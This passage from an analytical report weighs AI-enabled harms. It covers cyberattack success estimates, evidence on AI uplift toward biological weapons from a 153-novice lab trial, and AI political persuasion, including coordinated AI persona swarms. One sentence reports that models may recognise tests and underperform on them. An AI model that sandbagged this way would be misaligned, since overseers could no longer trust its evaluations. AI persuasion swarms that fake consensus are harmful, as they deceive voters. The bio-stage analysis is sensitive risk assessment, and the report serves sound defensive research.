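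The figure for large companies is shaky for a different reason. Its 60% success rate for attacks on real businesses comes from a range without defenders, which the later Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues give a second estimate based on the phases of an attack, using probabilities from Barrett and colleagues' *Toward quantitative modeling of cybersecurity risks due to AI misuse* (2025). For ransomware against a smaller firm, these probabilities are 0.60 for getting in, 0.50 for running the attacker's program, and between 0.65 and 0.90 for each of five later phases. Their product is 0.084, about a seventh of the 60% rate.

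The foothold that AISI gives the model explains only part of this difference. Leaving out the phase of getting in raises the product from 0.084 to 0.14, still far below 0.60. Anterola and colleagues don't resolve the conflict, but they note that Barrett and colleagues modelled ransomware, whereas the range ends in a network takeover, and that the two studies differ on which phases matter most. Barrett and colleagues expected AI to help most with getting in and running the first program, while Folkerts and colleagues found the bottlenecks in later phases. Replacing 0.60 with 0.084 would cut the added harm at large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and ordinary crime would make up about 95% of the total.

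The infrastructure row matters most for catastrophe, and its estimate of added harm is tiny because of two assumptions. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds only 2% to the number of attempts, and that the newcomers almost always fail because they lack a state's access, patience and strategic aims. Both assumptions may be reasonable for a model like Mythos Preview. But the calculation covers only the additional attempts, and leaves out any help that AI gives to the states and skilled groups that already attack infrastructure. In the paper's baseline, these groups make 60 attempts a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success causes $3 billion of damage. If AI raised their success rate to two in ten, the added harm would be $18 billion a year, as much as all the added harm at large companies.

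The number of attempts could also grow by much more than 2%. In an earlier RAND study, people without special training almost never solved the harder hacking exercises, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer, with instructions that required hardly any knowledge of security. It solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. This suggests that there may be many newcomers, but it does not show that novices can cause a blackout, because the exercises have no defenders and are far simpler than a power company's systems. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and no company can switch those models off or monitor who uses them.

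The ten rows are also less separate than the sum implies. Anterola and colleagues add them up as if they were independent, but acknowledge that criminals can use stolen passwords to start a ransomware attack on a large company. The same passwords may open the office network of a power or water company. In that case, a successful phishing email causes a small part of the ordinary harm and also completes the first step of a much longer attack, which somebody else may continue months later.

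## Biological weapons made with AI help

A biological attack is closer to all-or-nothing than most cyberattacks are. A thief can profit from stolen passwords even if nobody uses them to attack a power station, but most steps towards a biological weapon do no comparable harm. Someone who plans a biological attack has hurt nobody if they cannot produce the agent (the microbe or toxin meant to cause disease) or cannot spread it.

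Accidents are the main exception. Olvera notes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the testing such work requires can infect the people doing it or release the agent by mistake. If the agent is contagious, an attempt that never reaches its target could still start an outbreak.

### Six stages and their barriers

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, adapting a five-stage list from OpenAI, and name the main kind of barrier at each.

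| Stage | What it involves | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choosing an agent and planning the attack | Information |
| Acquisition | Obtaining the agent or the means to make it | Physical access and suppliers' checks |
| Enhancement | Making the agent more dangerous | Tacit knowledge |
| Formulation | Getting the agent into a usable state | Tacit knowledge |
| Delivery | Exposing people to the agent | Physical and operational |
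| Evasion | Getting past checks, detection and investigators | Institutions |

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether living cells are healthy. The stages are only roughly in order. An attacker who uses a known agent unchanged can skip enhancement, and evasion continues throughout, since suppliers check orders early on and investigators look for the culprit afterwards.

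A chatbot helps most with ideation and with the parts of enhancement that depend on information. Anterola and colleagues argue that even very large uplift at those stages may barely change the chance of a successful attack while acquisition, formulation and delivery remain hard. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting through ideation and a 5% chance at each of those three later stages. (These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.) The novice would then succeed about once in 16,000 attempts. Perfect advice on ideation would raise this only to about once in 8,000.

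Anterola and colleagues qualify this argument by noting that acquisition and delivery are OR-gates, meaning that an attacker who fails by one route may succeed by another. If acquisition offered three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of getting through it would be 14%, and the whole chain would be nearly three times as likely to succeed as with only one. But a novice who lacks the skill for one route may lack it for all of them, whereas an expert team may be able to choose among several. Anterola and colleagues leave open how many usable routes exist, and suspect that the number depends on the attacker.

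They also think the practical barriers are eroding. They cite software that plans laboratory work for researchers outside their own field, and a system that connects AI models to smart glasses and robots so that the models can assist during an experiment. Specialised AI tools that help biologists design proteins are still hard for outsiders to use. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, soon got lost in the output of one. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that within a few years people will ask AI agents to run the tools and explain the results.

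No system that Anterola and colleagues cite has carried out a complete attack chain. They conclude that the protection late bottlenecks provide is "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". Small gains at several bottlenecks also multiply. In the invented example, raising the chance of success at each of the three later stages from 5% to 10% would make the whole chain eight times as likely, while perfect advice on ideation would make it twice as likely.

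It is hard to tell how far this erosion has gone. AISI can run a model through a simulated network from the first step to the last, but nobody can responsibly run the same test with a biological weapon. Sophisticated biological attacks are also too rare for the historical record to settle the question. Anterola and colleagues point out that estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success all rest on expert judgement, with no outcomes to check them against.

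Most existing tests cover the informational stages, and AI models do very well on them. The Virology Capabilities Test, which is widely used, has 322 questions about laboratory problems. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with AI help scored 28%. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% working alone. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used older models, but it suggests that people who ask a model for help may miss much of the information it could provide. A written test also cannot show whether they could then do the work.

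### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public study of this question. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen biological questions. The other 76 had the internet alone.

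Both groups could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The only instruction they received was safety training and a short introduction to using AI. For each task they were given a goal and had to work out how to reach it and which of the supplied materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

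Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence, which modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring genetic material. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

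| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people did so with AI and five without. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the chance of completion by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

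The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among all 153 participants, the difference in cell culture success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the other group succeeded, a difference that met the standard.

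Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For completing the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35).

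### Why the two measures disagree

AI users did better at two of the three core tasks, but slightly fewer of them completed all three (four, compared with five in the group without AI). Both groups had more completions than would be expected if success at one task were unrelated to success at the others. In that case, multiplying the three success rates would give completion rates of about 2% with AI and 1.2% without, or one or two people in the AI group and about one in the other. AI would then make completion more than one and a half times as likely.

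The product of the task success rates is too low because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, and participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Most of the completions therefore came from a few people who did well throughout, and the comparison between the groups depended on how many of them each group happened to include. If one more person had finished in the AI group and one fewer in the other, the AI group would have had more completions.

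Completion was too rare for a trial of this size to measure AI's effect reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial would detect a doubling of the odds of completion only 36% of the time and a tripling 73% of the time. The result is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

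Hong and colleagues also recorded how far people got within each task. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored, all except the last step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry forward. A statistical model that allowed for this order still gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI users got further, depending on the task.

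The pattern resembles the results on AISI's corporate range, where Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average but never finished. Further progress can be an early sign of later success, since people who get further may need only a little more time or help. Until they finish making the virus, though, their partial work causes no harm.

The trial covered only part of an attack chain. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which removed most of the acquisition stage, and they did not test formulation or delivery. Participants did the core tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Novices attempting a real attack would face all of these difficulties and would also have to hide what they were doing.

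The trial could also understate what AI can do. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors notes that participants may have been slow to learn to use the models, and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone may not have been enough.

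### How much of the failure came from bad advice

Hong and colleagues had found that participants working on molecular cloning often got the wrong DNA sequences and materials from the models. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to measure how much these errors mattered. Their analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness non-profit.

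Before doing any practical work on this task, participants had to pick the right components from a supplied set and choose a method for joining them, which can be done entirely on a computer. According to the original study, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. It looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the practical work.

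Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks to see what they had used. Many had requested an assortment that happened to include the right components, but then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four used the right components but a wrong method. The other 29 used an approach that could have worked.

| Where the 77 people with AI ended up | Original record | After the reanalysis |
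|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Had an approach that could not work | 4 | 31 |
| Had a workable approach but failed in practice | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Counting only people who could have succeeded raises the success rate from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). Information problems were at least part of what stopped the other 31. This matters for forecasts because better models can eliminate bad advice even if nobody's manual skills improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle poorly worded questions better.

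The reanalysis cannot show how many of the 31 would have succeeded with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this, and say only that the success rate for the practical work could be "as high as 41%". The people who found a workable approach may have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case 41% is too high for everyone else. If the 41% rate did apply to all 60 who requested materials, about 25 people would have succeeded, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group without AI. That would be a large improvement at one task, but the 18% success rate for virus production would still have kept completion of the core sequence low.

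A participant can also misunderstand correct advice, or leave out a detail the model needs to answer correctly. A better model might solve only some of these problems. Good answers from a 2026 model to a 2025 participant's questions therefore suggest more uplift, but only a new trial could show how many more novices would succeed.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Olvera argues that practical skill will continue to protect people even as AI advice improves. Biological materials spoil, laboratory equipment drifts and breaks, and a mistake at one step may not show up until several steps later. Someone working in secret lacks the help available in an ordinary laboratory, where colleagues notice when something looks wrong and a technician repairs the machines. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, similarly says in Hindustan Times that people cannot learn from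 a textbook alone how to tell why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time.

To support the argument, Olvera calculates that someone with a 50% chance of completing each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. She concludes that the odds stay extremely low even if AI helps with some of the steps. The example doesn't quite support that conclusion. If AI made three of the seven steps certain, the chance would rise from 0.8% to 6%, which is low for one person but worrying if many people try. For Olvera to be right, a novice's chance of completing each remaining practical step must be well below 50%. The trial's results for molecular cloning and virus production suggest that this is true of some steps.

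Second tries would improve the odds here too. If each of the seven steps could be repeated once after a failure, with the same odds, the chance of completing them all would be 13%. Participants in the trial had unlimited attempts, and most still failed. Someone working in secret would have fewer, because every repeat takes time and money and adds to the risk of discovery. A repeat also helps only if the person can tell which step went wrong, which takes the kind of judgement Imperiale describes.

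In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak reply for SecureBio that the term “tacit knowledge” groups together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to follow a full procedure reliably, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but think the simplest forms of biological misuse require only the basic skills. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that thousands of school and university students enter a biological engineering competition every year.

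Those students mostly learn from teachers, so their numbers are weak evidence of how quickly someone could learn alone. The trial is better evidence, and it partly supports each side. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it within eight weeks. In both groups, fewer than one in five managed either of the other two core tasks. The reanalysis showed that some of the cloning failures had little to do with practical skill.

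*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a survey that accompanied the trial, gives reason for caution about experts' impressions of how hard the work is. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, though a group that small gives only a rough estimate. People who have done laboratory work for years may forget how much they once had to learn. That should slightly lower confidence in SecureBio's estimates of learning times, which also come from experienced laboratory scientists.

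The central disagreement is about which skills an attacker would need. If basic skills are enough, a patient novice could learn them within months, and good advice may be most of what is missing. If the work requires expert judgement, AI would have to replace years of laboratory experience. Trials can measure how quickly novices learn particular tasks but can't establish which tasks an attacker would need, and the people best placed to answer that have good reasons not to publish the details.

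### Help for people with expertise

AI might matter more to a trained biologist, for whom laboratory work may no longer be the bottleneck and information about planning or enhancement may be more useful. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model gives limited help to people who otherwise could not develop biological or chemical weapons, but said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of people with existing expertise.

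Anterola and colleagues collect the results of Anthropic's expert uplift trials, which compared the scores of laboratory plans made with and without AI. Plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those made without AI, and plans made with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as a warning level. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and found that it made more critical errors.

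The evidence is too thin to show either a steady climb towards the warning level or the apparent retreat that followed. The samples were small, and Anthropic published no uncertainty intervals for the ratios. Anterola and colleagues think both the rise and the dip may be noise. They add that recent models sometimes recognise when they are being tested and might then perform below their true ability.

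A plan that is excellent in nine respects can be useless because of a tenth, so one critical error may matter more than the average score. Doubling a plan's score therefore does not double the chance that it works. In 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, no plan was judged both to have benefited greatly from the model and to be likely to succeed. Whether any plan meets both criteria is a better guide to the chance of a complete attack than the ratio of scores.

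Planning exercises also don't test laboratory work. METR's post argues for trials of how much AI helps expert teams, and warns that these will be much harder to run than the trial with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs stricter oversight. Until someone runs such trials, the best laboratory evidence will be about novices, even though some of the most serious worries involve people with training.

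An attack also takes more than skill. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The same person seldom has both the skills and the desire to commit mass murder. Nobody knows how many people have the desire, but if AI made the skills common, more of them could try, and both the number of attempts and the chance of success in the expected-harm formula would rise.

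### What a successful attack does

Once an agent reaches its victims, how the harm grows depends on whether the disease passes from person to person. If it does not, the harm is roughly graded, so an attack that exposes half as many people to the same dose will cause about half as many casualties.

The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001, for example, killed five people. The attacker completed every stage needed to kill, but on a scale far below a catastrophe. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so the number of victims depended on how many people the contents of the letters reached. According to Transformer, the letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

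The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo partly succeeded at delivery in 1995, when its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. Transformer reports that the attack could have killed hundreds of people, and potentially thousands, if the cult had spread the sarin as it first planned. Sarin is a chemical weapon, but casualties in a biological attack rise with exposure in a similar way. The cult's earlier attempts to spread biological agents caused almost none of the intended harm and apparently killed no one, even though it had money, members with scientific training and several chances to try again.

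Contagion adds a threshold to the harm. Let R be the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If R is below 1 and stays constant, an outbreak that starts with n cases will reach about

n + nR + nR² + … = n/(1 − R)

cases in total before it dies out. Ten initial cases lead to about 20 in all if R is 0.5, and to about 100 if R is 0.9. The harm is still graded in the number of people first infected, since twice as many initial cases would lead to twice as many in total.

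Above 1, the sum no longer converges, and the outbreak can keep growing until too few people are left to infect. In the simplest textbook model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, nobody is immune at the start and nobody changes their behaviour. The share z of the population that a large outbreak eventually infects then satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

With R at 1.1, z is about 18%. If an outbreak began with ten cases in a city of a million people, raising R from 0.9 to 1.1 would increase total infections from about 100 to about 176,000 if the outbreak took hold. In this model, it would still die out by chance about one time in seven. In real outbreaks, people stay at home, doctors isolate patients, and governments may have vaccines. All of these lower R, so where the threshold falls depends on the response as well as on the disease.

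An attacker might complete every stage and still cause only a small outbreak, because the disease spreads too poorly to sustain itself. Changing an agent so that it spreads well enough would be much harder than using a known one. Olvera notes that a change that makes a disease spread more easily may also make it milder, and that nobody can know the result without testing.

The survey by Parry and colleagues gives an idea of how informed people connect laboratory skill to harm on this scale. They asked forecasters how likely it was that, in 2028, a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. After the forecasters learned the results of the trial, the median among those who answered again fell to 0.2%.

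Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a later trial found that 25% of novices completed the core tasks with AI and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore only about doubled the forecast risk, which would fit with the forecasters thinking that other stages would still stop most attempts. But the question also covered accidental leaks. If the forecasters expected many outbreaks to start by accident in professional laboratories, where the skill of novices has no effect, the risk of a deliberate attack could have risen much more steeply than the total.

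## Mass persuasion and elections

Persuasion works person by person and doesn't need a long chain of steps. A campaigner who sets out to change a million minds and changes only a thousand has still had an effect, whereas a novice who completes two of the three core laboratory tasks in making a virus has not made one. At the level of the individual, persuasion is therefore the clearest graded outcome of the six routes. Elections complicate this because the candidate with the most votes gets the whole office.

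### How far a conversation moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed 707 political positions with 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

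Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of the leading models of early 2025 at 10.6 points. If the trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times their computation would reach about 13.8 points. Persuasiveness thus rises smoothly but rather slowly, since each further 1.59 points takes ten times as much computation as the last.

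Changes in *post-training*, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of equal size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. Post-training was also used to make a second model that predicted which of a dozen or more possible replies would change a person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, as much as one of the GPT-4o versions. Someone who wants a persuasive model may therefore not need a large one.

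The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models that Hackenburg and colleagues told to argue with facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that the best combination of everything they tried would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start.

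About 30% of the claims that models made under the most persuasive conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. But telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the claims persuaded people.

### Against human experts

These results do not show whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 people in 18,978 typed conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. The best performers could win up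 to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, about 50 words every minute and a half. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters, so most of its advantage seems to come from how much it can say in the time available.

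In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

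### From opinions to votes

Researchers have also tested chatbots on voters during real election campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than people who already agreed. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Brewminate, relaying Nature's news coverage, reports shifts of about ten points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in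 Canada and Poland.

In the experiment, real voters talked with an AI about real candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The study measured what people said about the candidates and did not show that the conversations changed any election result.

A 3-point shift on such a scale also doesn't mean that 3% of voters change sides. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 will probably still vote for the opponent, while someone who goes from 48 to 51 may switch. Each voter thus has a threshold, but these thresholds largely average out over a large electorate because some voters are always close to the middle. A slightly more persuasive campaign therefore wins slightly more votes.

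In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. These were opinions on single policies, though, and voters may hold more firmly to their choice of party.

### What a one-point gain is worth

Suppose that a candidate's final lead, in percentage points, follows a normal distribution with mean m and a standard deviation of 3. The mean is the lead that the polls suggest, and the spread allows for polling errors and late changes of mind. The candidate wins if the final lead is above zero, which has probability

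P(win) = Φ(m/3)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the effect of adding one point to the expected lead.

| Expected lead | Chance of winning | Chance after a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| −5 | 5% | 9% |
| −2 | 25% | 37% |
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| +5 | 95% | 98% |

A voter who changes sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the lead shifts by one point when half a percent of voters switch. In a close race, a one-point shift raises a candidate's chance of winning by about 12 or 13 percentage points. For a candidate ten points behind, it raises the chance only from 4 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000. To give that candidate an even chance, a campaign would have to persuade 5% of all voters to switch.

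The number of people persuaded is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how close the race already was, which the persuader may have little control over. The same chatbot could therefore decide one election and have practically no effect on the next, so a government could not judge the danger from the model's persuasiveness alone.

Someone who can intervene in many elections depends less on luck. If a party is expected to lose each of a hundred separate races by two points, narrowing that gap by one point would raise its average number of wins from 25 to 37. A party that needs a majority in parliament then faces a second threshold, because the 12 extra seats matter most if they give it that majority.

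### Reaching the voters

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money. A real campaign has to reach its audience first. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates exposure from persuasion, since a voter must receive a message before they can accept or reject it.

In two experiments, chatbots were about as good as existing campaign material at getting people to accept a message. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. Support rose by about 13 percentage points at first and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In the second, which covered three policies, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements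 of 30 to 60 seconds.

This looks inconsistent with AI's clear lead over human experts in 2026. The later models may have been better, but the opponents were different too. Typing slowed the debaters, as it wouldn't someone making a video, and AI's advantage vanished when it had to write at the debaters' speed.

To measure the cost of reaching people, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with their model. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents to run the model. If one in twenty produced a lasting change of mind, as in the first experiment, each persuaded voter cost $74. Paying people to take part lowered that to between $48 and $53. The researchers estimated that conventional video advertising costs $100 per persuaded voter.

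That comparison depends on an assumption about how well experimental results carry over to the real world. Twelve experts estimated how much of the video's effect would survive outside the experiment, and their median estimate was 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest estimate, 1%, and did not discount the chatbot's effect. At the median, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7, far less than persuading one by chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because the people it reached through Meta seemed less engaged than the paid participants.

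Nearly all of the $3.68 was the cost of finding someone for the model to talk to, so making the model cheaper to run would hardly change the cost per persuaded voter. Doubling the model's lasting effect would halve that cost.

The chatbot would also reach few people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 (0.9%) replied to the chatbot at least twice. If the researchers showed the same invitation to 130 million American adults, they would expect about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. If all 130 million voted in a single national election and each of the 57,000 switched sides, the lead would change by about 0.09 points. The chance of winning for a candidate expected to lose by 2 points would rise from 25% to 26%.

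### Do the obstacles stop the effect or only shrink it?

If a required step in an attack chain has a 0.9% chance of success, almost every attempt will fail. In the Meta example, 0.9% is the share of people who respond, which is still more than a million people. The rates multiply in the same way in both cases, but an attacker has to get through every step, while a campaign only needs some voters to get through. Low reach, short attention and fading memories therefore mostly reduce the effect of mass persuasion proportionally.

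The effect of persuasion fades. The experiments fairly consistently found that between a third and two-fifths of the initial effect remained after about a month, and the September follow-up found 14% left after a median of ten months. A campaign could lose less of the effect by talking to voters in the last week before the election, but its rivals want to reach voters then too, and advertising prices tend to rise as an election approaches. It could also talk to the same people repeatedly, but nobody has established whether the effects add up or whether people stop listening.

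Counter-persuasion can offset most of what one side gains from chatbots. Suppose one side's chatbots talk to 10% of voters and persuade 2% of them to switch sides, which adds 0.4 points to its lead. If the other side reaches 8% of voters with equal success, it takes back 0.32 points. If both sides had equal reach and skill, their efforts would cancel however persuasive the models were, so the effect on the result depends on how far the two sides differ in these.

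That difference may depend on the companies that make the models. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that even where both sides have the best systems, a developer could favor one side by deciding which positions its model will argue for. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a developer who wanted to influence them wouldn't have to pay $3.63 a conversation to reach them. A slight bias in one widely used model could reach more voters than any campaign in Chen and colleagues' calculations, and it would push them all in the same direction.

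People may resist AI persuasion if they notice political bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as biased. Knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to offer little protection, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

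A few obstacles can stop an entire campaign at once, whereas each indifferent voter only reduces its effect. A platform that finds a network of automated accounts can delete them all on the same day, and a messaging service that verifies its users can keep such accounts from joining.

### The dispute over mass effects

In May 2025 Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat to democracy through mass persuasion than existing methods did, though they expected this could change. The first evidence that AI models persuade better than expert humans in typed conversation came later, and it weakens one part of their case. Their argument about exposure has held up better. Even Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is, and that 14-minute conversations like theirs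 are hard to bring about outside a paid survey.

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of conventional political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They consider the chatbot effects larger, but caution that voters outside an experiment hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

Other researchers worry more about many AI personas acting together than about one chatbot talking to one voter. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of systems that coordinate themselves, join online communities and make it look as if many people agree. Three of them, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, distinguish swarms from older networks of automated accounts in the essay *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, where they describe a swarm as "less like a megaphone and more like a coordinated social organism". The Max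 Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* identifies the main danger as synthetic consensus, an illusion of widespread agreement that can shift opinions and norms.

Flooding social media would avoid the problem that limited Chen and colleagues' chatbots, which was that people had to agree to a long political conversation. People would only have to read a forum they already use. Chen and colleagues say this approach might be more cost-effective than the method they studied.

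Swarms might also introduce a threshold that one-to-one persuasion lacks. For example, 100 people on a forum might share an unpopular opinion but wait for company before voicing it. One will speak after seeing one other person do so, the next after seeing two, and so on up to 100. Nobody speaks until a single fake persona sets off the first person, who sets off the second, until all 100 have spoken. But if the person who was waiting for five others decides to wait for six, the chain stops after four people, and the operator needs a second persona to restart it. One fake persona can therefore have almost no effect or a large one, depending on details that neither the operator nor the forum's members can see.

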